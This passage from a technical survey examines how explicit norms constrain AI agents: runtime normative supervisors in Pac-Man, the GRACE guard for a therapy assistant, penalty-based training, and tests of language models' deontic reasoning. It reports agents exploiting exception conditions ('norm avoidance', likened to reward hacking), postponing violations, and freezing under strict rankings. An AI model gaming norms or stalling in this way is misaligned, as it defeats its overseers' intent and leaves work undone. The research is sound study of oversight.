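Their decision method gives each norm a weight. For each possible decision, the agent considers every situation compatible with its beliefs and finds the largest total weight of norms it might violate. It then chooses the decision with the smallest such total. Suppose the car must move right if an emergency vehicle approaches from behind (weight 1) and must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief about whether there is a cyclist. Moving right could violate the norm with weight 2, while staying put would violate the norm with weight 1, so the car stays. If there is no cyclist, this is the wrong decision, since moving right would have violated neither norm.

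Engesser and Ciabattoni then restate the norms in terms of beliefs:

- If you have ruled out a cyclist and think that an emergency vehicle is approaching, move right.
- Do not move right if you consider a cyclist possible.

The unsure car now violates no norm by staying put, whether or not there is a cyclist. The researchers prove that the best decision given the agent's beliefs is also the best given the facts if the problem is "local" and "truthful". A problem is local, roughly, if the agent's own beliefs settle which norms apply and what they require. It is truthful if the agent has no false beliefs about the things it cannot control. Existing optimisation programs can find the best decision for a local problem once it is translated into weighted partial MaxSAT, the task of satisfying all compulsory constraints and the most valuable possible set of optional ones. The researchers have not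 yet implemented this translation or measured its speed.

The logic has no degrees of belief, so a car that can never completely rule out a cyclist will never make way for an ambulance. If the car could estimate the probability p of a cyclist, it could compare the expected penalties, 2p for moving and 1 for staying. It would then move whenever p was below one half, which is far too reckless. Weights that work for ranking two norms may therefore be useless for deciding how much risk to accept, and a designer who adds probabilities has to choose the weights again.

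Norms about beliefs also hide some mistakes. Suppose the car's sensors miss a cyclist, so the car believes that nobody is there. The restated norms then require it to move right, and it hits the cyclist without violating either norm. Even an auditor who knows the cyclist was there would find no violation, because the norms' conditions refer only to what the car believed. The auditor therefore needs the original norm about cyclists as well as the version about beliefs that the car acts on.

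## Checking an agent's actions against norms as it runs

Once norms and observations are written as formulas, a program called a normative supervisor can check each action just before the agent carries it out. The agent keeps the policy it has learned, and the norms stay in a separate file that people can read. An older safety technique called shielding works in a similar way, but it usually determines which actions to block before the agent starts operating. A normative supervisor judges actions against the norms at each step, so people can change the norms while the agent is in use.

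Neufeld and colleagues built such a supervisor in 2021 for an agent that plays Pac-Man. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested it with more norms and over many more games.

### How the supervisor works

Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. The game ends if a ghost catches Pac-Man. But after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them for extra points. The researchers added a "vegan" norm that forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts, written in defeasible deontic logic as the rule ⇒O ¬eat.

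The supervisor goes through four steps before each move:

1. The agent reports where it and the ghosts are, whether the ghosts are scared, and which of its five moves (north, south, east, west and stop) are possible. A translator turns this report into facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2,3)" and "a scared ghost is at (2,5)".
2. The translator adds the constitutive norms that matter in this position. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or could step into it.
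3. SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, derives the prohibitions. Here the ghost could step to (2,4), the cell that Pac-Man would enter, so moving north is forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the policy picks the move with the highest Q-value from the rest.

The rule about reachable cells is deliberately cautious, since the ghost may well go elsewhere. SPINdle took about a millisecond on average to compute its conclusions, but it rarely processed more than 50 rules.

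Sometimes every possible move is forbidden. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". It takes each move in turn, adds the assumption that this move is obligatory, runs the prover again and computes

score = norms applied − norms defeated

A norm that forbids the move counts as defeated. The agent makes the move with the highest score, and the policy breaks ties. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century author of the Mīmāṃsā school, who held that when commands conflict, one should prefer the command that conflicts with the fewest others.

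Counting norms in this way ignores how serious they are and makes the result depend on how they are worded. Suppose the clinic's assistant can call an ambulance only by disclosing a patient's name and address. If the norm base has one norm requiring it to call for help and separate norms against disclosing names and addresses, calling breaks two norms and not calling breaks one. The assistant would therefore score better by leaving the patient without help. If a single norm covered both names and addresses, the two options would tie.

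The supervisor can also apply contrary-to-duty norms. In one test, the researchers added a norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so standing still. They then returned to a recorded position in which Pac-Man could not avoid the risk of eating a ghost. The supervisor now recommended only stopping, because moving east or west would have broken both norms.

### Vegan and vegetarian Pac-Man

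The maze was a grid of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two power pellets. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost and 500 for winning, and lost a point with every step. The highest possible score was 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

Neufeld and colleagues used two trained policies. The "hungry" one had learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "safe" one could not tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones and had learned to avoid both. Under a second, "vegetarian" norm base, Pac-Man could eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. These are the results over 1,000 games:

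| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 1,740 |
| Hungry, vegan norm | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Safe, no supervisor | 90.5% | 1,208 | about 67 |
| Safe, vegan norm | 91.4% | 1,217 | 20 |
| Hungry, vegetarian norm | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 blue, about 790 orange |

With the supervisor, the hungry agent ate almost none of the ghosts it would otherwise have eaten, and it won about as many games as before. Its score fell because it earned fewer points from eating ghosts. But the safe policy did almost as well without any logic, because it had been trained to avoid ghosts. The supervisor therefore adds little to suitable training for a single fixed norm in a simple game.

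The supervisor's advantage is clearer in the last row. To get a vegetarian agent, the researchers deleted the rule about the orange ghost without changing the hungry policy. The safe policy would have needed new training, because it avoided every ghost. The supervisor also records the facts and norms behind its verdicts, so people can see why it blocked a move.

### Why violations remained

Neufeld and colleagues ran the first test over only 100 games, and the supervised hungry agent ate no ghosts. An agent that had trained for longer ate the 43 ghosts in the longer test. The supervisor saved a report each time no compliant move existed, and nearly all these reports showed Pac-Man in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side. The only other case was a dead end with a ghost at its entrance, which occurred once in 2,000 games. The researchers proved that no other position in the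 vegan game leaves Pac-Man without a compliant move.

The supervisor could not prevent these traps because it checks one move at a time. Each step into the corridor was permitted, and by the time the ghosts closed in, it was too late. An agent that planned ahead might have stayed out of the corridor while the ghosts were scared.

Pac-Man could also eat a ghost without breaking any norm in its norm base if both entered the cell with a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no norm forbade the move. The game then made the ghost scared and let Pac-Man eat it. The constitutive norms did not cover this way of eating a ghost, and the prover could not detect the omission.

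The researchers used the reports to write a new norm that kept Pac-Man away from the dangerous places when a ghost was near. In 100 vegetarian games, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost without this norm and none with it, too small a difference to show that the norm worked. In the later test of 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate none with or without the norm.

### When the policy does not know about the norms

The researchers also tried a stricter rule that forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games, even though it does not need power pellets to win. The ban created new dead ends where ghosts could trap it. The policy had also been trained without the ban, so it still rated the blocked move as best. When the second-best move was to stand still, Pac-Man did so, sometimes until a ghost caught it.

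When the researchers extended the ban to whole regions around the power pellets, Pac-Man lost every game because it could no longer reach some of the food. The supervisor puts every norm, however unimportant, above every goal. That is right for a norm against killing people, but a company would probably not want a badly drafted rule about office supplies to stop its assistant from working.

Norms that relax after a violation may encourage an agent to break them. In one version, Pac-Man was free to eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm, and it ate 97 ghosts over 1,000 games after 55 violations. In another, it could afterwards eat only ghosts of the colour it had already eaten, and it ate 68 ghosts after 57 violations. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra reward drew the agent into traps more often than under the plain vegan norm, which it violated 43 times. That difference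 could be chance, but the worry is reasonable because an agent that keeps learning under such a norm can gain from its first violation. They conclude that training should take account of norms too, for instance by withholding rewards that the agent gets from violations.

### An answer-set version

In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) kept the game but replaced the theorem prover with an answer-set solver. They wrote norms as weak constraints, which the solver may violate for a penalty. Each has a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, then at the next level, and so on, so one violation at a high level counts for more than any number at lower levels. Within a level, designers can set the weights so that several small duties together count as much as a large one. In the ambulance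 case, a designer could put the duty to call for help on a higher level than the norms about names and addresses.

They tested this with three norms:

- Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost.
- It must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost.
- It must stop for one move after eating a ghost.

The first norm ranked above the other two. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, compared with 13 blue and 18 orange under the plain vegan norm. Some of the orange ghosts were permitted, but the drop in blue ghosts eaten suggests that the ranking also worked when Pac-Man had to eat either a blue ghost or an orange one.

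Under the vegan norm, the answer-set version ate 31 ghosts and the original supervisor ate 43, a difference that could be due to chance. The answer-set version's average running time was also shorter, at 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1. Under the vegetarian norm, it probably did not win less often than the original. Hatschka and colleagues report that their agent won 90.6% of games against 94% for the original, and suggest that it chooses to lose rather than eat a ghost. But the 94% comes from the original supervisor's first 100 games, and in its test of 1,000 games it won 89.3%.

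The new solver still does not handle norms that require planning ahead. Hatschka and colleagues give the example "See to it that the child stays dry." An agent can refrain from splashing the child and still fail, because it also has to keep the child indoors when rain is coming. They suggest that logics with a notion of time may suit such norms better.

Both versions also need people to write the norms in advance, and both work mainly by removing actions. Removing actions suits a prohibition, such as one on eating ghosts. For a duty to rescue somebody, the system has to know which long series of moves would lead to a rescue, and the agent has to be able to carry it out. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) addresses the need to write norms in advance. It proposes a shield that uses Horty's theory of reasons and learns from a "moral judge", who corrects the agent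 case by case. This work led to GRACE.

### GRACE and the therapy assistant

Pac-Man has only five moves, so a supervisor can judge all of them beforehand. A language model can write endlessly many different messages. GRACE therefore first derives which types of action are permitted, such as "report the risk", and then checks only the particular action that the model proposes:

Φ = MoralModule(o)

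a′ = DecisionModule(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a′, Φ, o)

Here o is the current observation, Φ is the set of permitted action types, a′ is the proposed action and a is the action the system carries out. The guard accepts a′ if it belongs to at least one type in Φ. Otherwise it sends the decision back to the decision module or suggests an alternative.

In the example of the therapy assistant, the norm base starts with two defaults:

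- δ1: if data is sensitive, protect it.
- δ2: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

The second ranks above the first. The patient's message about the park triggers only δ1, so the assistant at first does nothing. The overseer corrects it by specifying what it did (nothing), what type of action it should have taken (report the risk), and the reason (harm was foreseeable).

The moral module uses this to find the fault. "Report the risk" was not among the permitted types, so the norm base has to change. If it had been, the fault would have been in the decision module or the guard. The moral module adds a third default, δ3: if harm is foreseeable, report the risk. It ranks δ3 above every default that was triggered in the criticised case, here only δ1.

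One correction thus changes the assistant's behaviour at once, without retraining, and leaves a record of the reason. But it also applies to many cases the overseer did not consider, because every foreseeable harm now outranks every piece of private data. If a patient says he will probably drink too much at his sister's wedding, the assistant may tell somebody. Further corrections can add exceptions, but only after an overseer has noticed a bad disclosure. Two overseers may also disagree about which default should rank higher, and a strict ranking cannot include both answers.

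Because of how the module ranks new defaults, it also doesn't settle what the assistant should do when the patient asks it not to intervene. δ2 played no part in the earlier correction, so it has no ranking relative to δ3, and the language model has to choose. The opaque component that the explicit norms were supposed to constrain therefore decides the hardest question in the example, whether to override a patient's wish in order to protect him. The derivation explains why both options were permitted, but not why the model picked one of them.

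The guard can also allow actions it should block, because in Horty's theory a stronger reason defeats a weaker one even if the agent does not act on the stronger one. δ3 therefore removes the duty to protect the patient's location even if the assistant decides not to report. Suppose the assistant follows the patient's wish and then sends his location to an advertiser. This does not interfere with his plans, so it belongs to a permitted type of action, and the guard would allow it. One remedy would be to derive the obligations again after the model has made its choice. Without δ3, the other two defaults are compatible, so both would apply.

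Finally, the assistant may be unable to do anything that the norms permit. If it has to report a risk but has no way to contact anyone, the guard rejects every proposal and the assistant again does nothing. Jahn and colleagues don't describe an equivalent of the lesser-evil score for such cases.

### Results from a prototype

Jahn and colleagues give no measurements for their two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. However, one of them, Dargasz, measured an earlier version of the design in reinforcement learning for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025). The thesis uses a small simulated world in which an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People walk about and sometimes fall into the river, and the agent can push someone in by bumping into them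 on the bridge.

The agent learned two defaults: a person on the bridge is a reason not to push, and a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. A program acting as the overseer taught it to rank the rescue higher. Separately trained neural networks carry out the verdicts. One takes control when the agent has a duty to rescue somebody, and another predicts which moves would push a person off the bridge, so that a shield can block those moves. Unlike the Pac-Man supervisor, this agent can pursue a moral goal as well as avoid forbidden moves.

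The agent delivered its package in all 1,000 test runs. Somebody fell into the water in 631 runs, and the agent carried out a rescue in each of them. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of runs in which its two duties conflicted, so the pushes followed from the ranking it had learned.

An agent that had learned only from rewards did better in the same world. It carried out a rescue in all 874 runs in which somebody fell in, and it pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait for the bridge to clear and still help in time. Dargasz argues that this agent relied on how long people take to drown in this simulation and would do worse elsewhere, whereas an explicit ranking carries over to new situations. That is plausible, but Dargasz does not test it in the thesis, because the method used to train the comparison agent does not work in worlds with random events.

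The reason-based agent did face random events in its tests, but because its ranking of duties was fixed, it attempted the rescue even when it was less likely to succeed. Its norms did not refer to the chance of success. Every run began with the two duties in conflict. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed someone off the bridge in 456. When the chance was 30%, it arrived in time in only 413 runs and pushed someone in 450.

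Some failures had nothing to do with the reasoning. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the agent still derived the duty to rescue them but usually went to the old place, and it managed a rescue in only 99 of 396 runs. Retraining the rescue network fixed this without changes to the rest of the agent. In addition, the overseer's rules counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation of the duty not to push people, while the agent's network had learned only to avoid actual pushes. The overseer therefore flagged the agent's behaviour even when the agent had derived the right obligation.

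Another test used two bridges, with a person standing permanently on the one on the shorter route. The agent had learned that route without the shield. With the shield on, it kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and delivered none of its 1,000 packages. After training with the shield on, it took the other bridge and delivered all of them. Pac-Man had got stuck in a similar way when the supervisor blocked the power pellets. A new norm can therefore take effect without retraining, but the agent may need retraining to complete its task under that norm. GRACE gives its decision module the permitted types of action, and a language model may be able to use this information to plan without further training, but Jahn and colleagues have not yet tested this.

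## Training agents with penalties for breaking norms

A normative supervisor may step in too late for the agent to take a good alternative. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose route crosses private land. With a supervisor, the car drives up to the boundary and has to turn back, when it would have been better to choose another route at the start. An agent can learn to plan ahead if the norms are part of its training. The logic determines when the agent has broken a norm, and each violation lowers its reward.

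### Using the supervisor in training

Neufeld used the theorem prover from the Pac-Man supervisor to compute a second reward alongside the points in the game:

R_norms(s, a) = −1 if the norm base forbids action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns two Q-values for each action, one for points and one for violations. Neufeld tried two ways of combining them. A weighted sum multiplies the violation value by a weight w and adds it to the value for points. Under strict priority, the agent considers only the actions with the best violation value and picks the one with the highest value for points. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best, because doubling it doubles the violation value of every policy. With the weighted sum, however, the designer must still decide how heavily violations count against points by choosing w.

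The first test used a grid of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, which Pac-Man was not to eat. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Both ways of combining the values gave the same results:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
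| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play. Penalties alone preserved its play but left about a sixth of the violations. Combining the two worked best, and Neufeld recommends doing so.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agent had to estimate Q-values from a few features of the game, such as how many ghosts were nearby. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost, the prover stopped penalising the agent for eating it, but the agent went on avoiding both ghosts. Its features did not distinguish the ghosts by colour, so it could not learn a norm that depended on colour. With separate features for the two ghosts, the agent ate the blue one regularly and the orange one only 20 times in 1,000 games.

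The method also has trouble with contrary-to-duty norms because it gives every forbidden action the same penalty. Suppose the clinic's assistant ought to alert the cardiologist and, if it does not, ought to alert a nurse. Alerting only the nurse and doing nothing both violate the main norm, so they get the same penalty, and the agent has no reason to alert the nurse rather than do nothing.

### From a norm to a violation specification

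In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, gave each norm its own penalty. They also replaced the theorem prover with temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another. A conditional norm (a, x) becomes the formula

♢(a ∧ ¬x)

where ♢ means "at some point". The formula is true of a sequence of events if, at some point, the condition a holds and the required x does not. It is a violation specification, and it does not express the obligation itself, which this temporal logic cannot do. The approach follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed defining an obligation by the sanction that follows if somebody fails to meet it.

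Temporal logic can also express deadlines, which the supervisor could not handle. Write p U q for "p holds until q happens", and let d be the deadline. The violation specifications are then:

- **x must happen before d:** ♢(a ∧ (¬x U d))
- **x must remain true until d:** ♢(a ∧ (¬d U ¬x))

The clinic's assistant breaks a norm of the first type if it doesn't alert the cardiologist within an hour of a patient reporting chest pain. It breaks a norm of the second type if it hangs up before the ambulance arrives when it should have kept the patient on the line.

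In a Markov decision process, the reward can depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened an hour ago. The researchers therefore convert each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. The automaton for the cardiologist norm needs three states: no alert is due, an alert is due, and the norm has been violated. Chest pain moves it from the first state to the second. An alert moves it back, and the end of the hour moves it on to the third. The agent's description of its situation includes the state of every automaton, so the agent can learn that an alert is due. Its reward becomes

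R′ = R − Σ rᵢ

where R is the ordinary reward for the task and the sum adds up the penalties rᵢ for all norms violated at that step.

After a violation, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one. For most norms, it returns to its initial state. If a norm requires x to remain true until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state, because the norm is still in force. Without these resets, an agent that had broken a norm once would receive no penalty for breaking it again.

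### Why rewarding compliance misfires

The method adapts one from *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018). In the earlier method, an authority writes formulas describing how the agent should behave, and the agent earns extra reward when it satisfies them. But an agent also satisfies a conditional norm whenever the norm's condition is false. It therefore earns the reward at every step in which it does nothing wrong, and it can earn more by making the task last longer.

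Neufeld and colleagues work through an example in which a merchant collects ore and wood to sell at a market, but a norm forbids taking wood. The merchant earns 50 points for collecting a unit and 100 for delivering it, with a discount factor of 0.9. It also earns r points for every step in which it complies. Bandits attack on the way. The merchant can fight them off and go on, or it can make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, each of which complies with the norm and earns r, and then lose 50 points. No value of r produces the right behavior throughout, because the merchant leaves the wood alone only if r is above 103.1 and goes to market instead of staying with the bandits only if r is below 60.0.

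If the merchant is instead penalized for taking wood, staying with the bandits earns it nothing. Any penalty above 103.1 then makes the honest trip to market the best of these three options.

The researchers tested three small norm bases in a larger version of this game. In one, the merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5) and, under a contrary-to-duty norm, had to hand over its goods if attacked in one (penalty 120). When the only way forward led through a dangerous area, the merchant went in and handed over its goods. It still followed the main norm afterwards, avoiding a second dangerous area even though the route through it offered more resources. The merchant also learned the norms in the other two tests, which covered a permission to take wood once and a duty to reach the market before sunset.

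### Computing the penalties from a ranking

The researchers found these penalties by trial and error, which becomes impractical when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) shows how to compute them from a strict ranking of the norms. The program first finds all the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties. From these it selects the one that violates the top norm least, breaking ties with each lower norm in turn. It then calculates the smallest penalties under which this policy earns the most reward. For the merchant's two norms about danger and bandits, the computed penalties were 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the size of those the researchers had chosen by hand.

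In another case, the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset ranked above its duty to avoid danger, and the only timely route led through a dangerous area. With only the norm about danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the one dangerous area it had to and avoided the other. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, so the penalties alone would suggest the wrong ranking. The more important norm probably had the smaller penalty because the merchant also earns money by reaching the market, whereas avoiding danger leaves it with fewer resources.

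The researchers prove that an agent trained to the optimum under these penalties minimises violations in the order of the ranking. But they discount future violations at the same rate as future rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count for about 0.7 of one violation now, so an agent could minimise violations in the theorem's sense by postponing them, even if it then commits more of them.

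Keeping a separate Q-value for each norm also makes it possible to suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without repeating the most demanding computation. For the two norms about sunset and danger, that computation took about two and a half hours and required a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

### Conflicting norms and neural networks

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extended the method to agents that use neural networks instead of tables. The agents learned by two standard methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. They played Pac-Man in a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The highest possible score was 1,795, or 995 without eating ghosts.

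The researchers combined four norms in different ways:

- **Vegan:** Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- **Blue permission:** it may eat the blue ghost, which together with the vegan norm makes it "vegetarian".
- **Hungry:** it must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- **Stop:** if it eats a ghost, it must give up a turn.

For each combination, the table shows the learning method the researchers chose in preliminary tests. Every figure is an average over 20 separately trained agents, which each played 10,000 games.

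| Norms | Games won | Average score | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games with missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 85% | 1,498 | (3.64 ghosts in all) | 73% |
| Vegan (DQN) | 93% | 869 | 0.009 | – |
| Vegetarian (DQN) | 90% | 1,214 | 0.05 | – |
| Hungry (PPO) | 83% | 1,441 | – | 6% |
| Hungry and vegan (PPO) | 82% | 909 | 1.03 | 4% |
| Hungry and vegetarian (DQN) | 89% | 1,223 | 0.21 | 17% |
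| Hungry, vegan and stop (PPO) | 90% | 1,030 | 1.10 | 3% |

The hungry and vegan norms conflict, and the hungry norm ranks higher. The best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost in time, and it learned to do nearly that. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. When the stop norm was added, it almost always gave up its turn after eating a ghost. These cases are difficult for deontic logic, and the trained agent handles them without a reasoner running during the game.

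But the result depended heavily on the learning method. With the same two conflicting norms and the same penalties, DQN missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. The agent also often broke either the hungry or the vegetarian norm, although these don't conflict, since Pac-Man can satisfy both by eating the blue ghost. A different pair of penalties reduced missed deadlines from 17% to 8% and forbidden ghosts from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, so the researchers' search had not found the best penalties. An auditor could not have predicted any of these differences from the norm base alone.

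### When strict ranking stops the agent from acting

The researchers searched for penalties because computing them was infeasible in a game of this size, but they also had doubts about strict rankings. Suppose a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, while staying parked in a garage may carry none. A strict ranking compares policies on collisions first and considers the other norms and the passenger's destination only to break ties, so the car stays in the garage. Similarly, when the norms had strict priority in the larger maze of Neufeld's 2022 experiment, Pac-Man stood still at its starting point, where it was in no danger of eating a ghost.

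Neufeld and colleagues use a weaker ranking, which allows a large improvement on a lower norm to justify a small loss on a higher one. They score each trained agent by

ζ = (average score ÷ highest possible score) + Σ b^w(i) × (1 − average violations of norm i ÷ most possible)

where w(i) is the norm's rank, counted from the bottom, and b controls how much each step in rank matters. With b = 10, a norm of rank 1 has a weight of 10 and a norm of rank 2 a weight of 100. As b grows, the ranking becomes strict. For each norm base, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with each, and kept the combination with the highest ζ. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search at that length takes about 2,500 core hours.

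Calculations for the hungry and vegetarian norms show that higher values of b would have led to penalties that reduced missed deadlines only slightly but made Pac-Man eat many more orange ghosts. This supports a weaker ranking in Pac-Man, but b = 10 would be far too weak for the car. If a completed trip counts as 1, staying parked counts as 0, and avoiding collisions has a weight of 10, the car should drive whenever the probability of a collision is below 10%. To limit the acceptable risk to one in a million, b would have to be a million. Ranking norms with this formula therefore means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the people who choose b need to know that they are making that decision.

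### Keeping the norm as a constraint

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) use constraints instead of penalties. Their agent maximises its ordinary reward, but only among policies that satisfy a formula such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering a hazard first". They treat such formulas as the content of obligations in a deontic logic about what an agent ought to bring about. They keep these obligations separate from the reward partly because researchers have shown that ordinary step-by-step rewards cannot capture some requirements of temporal logic, and they suspect that the same holds for their formulas.

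The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it removes the actions that would make the probability of success too low and considers the most rewarding of the rest. It switches to that action only if doing so increases the reward, and it stops when no single switch would increase it.

Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the final policy satisfies the norm and that no single permitted change would improve it. But the algorithm as printed checks the probability of success from the state where the action changes, not from the start. Suppose the agent reaches some halfway state 90% of the time, and a new action there succeeds 86% of the time. The action passes a threshold of 85%, but the probability of success from the start is only about 77%. To ensure that the final policy satisfies the norm, the algorithm would have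 to recheck the probability from the start after each change.

The method can also settle on a poor policy. In a test with six states, it found a policy with a value of 26.0, when the best policy had a value of 78.7. Random exploration helped, but on a harder formula at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. The algorithm also needs the probability of every transition as input, which the merchant and Pac-Man agents did not. It does not yet handle conflicting norms.

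### Does a penalty forbid an act or put a price on it?

In the merchant example, a penalty of 120 is enough to stop the merchant from taking wood that sells for 100 points. If the price rose to 200, the penalty would have to be above 156. A merchant that had learned the new price would therefore take the wood and accept the penalty of 120, unless a supervisor blocked the action, which it would still do at the higher price.

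Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a penalty alone cannot make an action forbidden. It can only make the action worse, because rewards come in degrees and right and wrong do not. They suggest that only the best policy determines what is wrong: an action is morally wrong if a policy that maximised a purely moral reward would not include it. This requires a moral reward separate from the reward for the task. They criticise an earlier Pac-Man agent because its supposedly ethical policy came from rewards that mixed points for food with penalties for ghosts.

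By this standard, the 2025 version of the merchant is better than the 2026 version of Pac-Man, because the merchant's norms remain separate objectives until the weights combine them. The Pac-Man agent receives a single sum because the researchers wanted to use standard deep-learning software, which to their knowledge does not support separate objectives. The automata still record whether each norm was broken, so an auditor can count violations even though the agent learned only from the sum.

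Some norms arguably need a penalty, or at least a threshold, rather than an outright ban. No car can guarantee that it will never hit anyone, so a norm against collisions has to allow some risk, whether through b or a probability such as 0.85. But an assistant can always comply with a norm against sending a patient's file to an advertiser, and no profit should justify breaking it. A designer could therefore use penalties or thresholds for outcomes that depend partly on chance, and block outright the actions that the agent can always avoid.

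An agent trained with penalties can also follow the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose, for instance by bringing about the conditions for an exception. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) calls this norm avoidance. A merchant that may take wood only when it carries none could drop its load and take more wood without being penalized for breaking the norm. In the game, it would lose points for dropping goods away from the market, but that rule is separate from the norm. Alcaraz compares norm avoidance to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to earn reward without doing what its designers wanted.

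### How far these results carry

Pac-Man is much simpler than an open-ended task such as running a clinic's front desk. The norm bases contain at most three norms, and the game supplies exact labels. Even agents that learned from images of the game received these labels. These agents learned the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norms separately, but the researchers could not train good policies for the hungry norm in combination with the others. The penalty for missing the hungry norm's deadline comes long after the moves that caused it, so the agent struggles to connect the two.

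An agent also has to break norms during training to learn the penalties for breaking them. This is harmless in a game, but a clinic would need realistic simulated patients before it could let an assistant learn about privacy this way. Neufeld and colleagues leave driving, other realistic tasks and the problem of recognising labels to future work. They warn that a faulty labelling function would penalise innocent actions and miss real violations, and a policy trained on the wrong penalties has to be retrained.

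## Logical rules placed around language models

A language model can read norms in ordinary English, so a company could put its rulebook in the prompt and let the model decide what to do. Adding a reasoner or programmed checks is only worth the effort if it prevents mistakes the model would otherwise make, or if the company needs a guarantee that no prompt can provide.

### Can models reason about norms on their own?

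In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a sentence about what somebody must or may do and decided whether a second sentence followed from it. In the second, it applied a general rule to a particular person. For example, if all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia need not, then Mia is not a first-year student. The results date from October 2025, and the best model, GPT-4o, is now more than two years old. Without worked examples, it solved 84% of the problems in the first task and 78% in the second.

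GPT-4o's strangest failure was in inferring permission from obligation. Whatever you must do, you may do, but GPT-4o accepted this inference in only 57% of cases, even though it always accepted the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The failure was partly due to wording. One of the five phrasings of permission was "you can choose to", and when told that you must take care of your health, GPT-4o did not conclude that you can choose to do so. That is a sensible answer in ordinary English, where "can choose to" suggests that you may also choose not to. If all five phrasings were equally common, this one could explain about half of the errors.

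Some of the other errors are debatable too. GPT-4o went from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie" in 60% of cases, which the answer key counts as an error. This is Ross's paradox again, and the step is valid under all four operators of input/output logic. Models also tended to conclude that Mia need not submit assignments if she is not a first-year. This doesn't follow, since another rule might require her to, but a system with a permissive default would draw the same conclusion if its norm base contained no such rule.

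The effect of content is more worrying. In the first task, GPT-4o was right in 94% of cases when the sentences agreed with common sense and in 72% when they contradicted it. From "you are not permitted to do this", it always inferred a duty not to do it if the norm was ordinary, but only 9 times out of 20 if the norm was absurd. Companies often have rules that nobody would guess, and a logical reasoner would apply them as strictly as familiar ones. It would also apply a rule made absurd by a drafting error.

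In *Deontological Keyword Bias* (June 2025), Park, Lee and Choi added words such as "must" and "should" to everyday sentences that express no real duty. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as "deontic" (expressing a duty) and 98% of the altered ones. The added words also affected people's judgments, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how far a sentence expressed an obligation, people's average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

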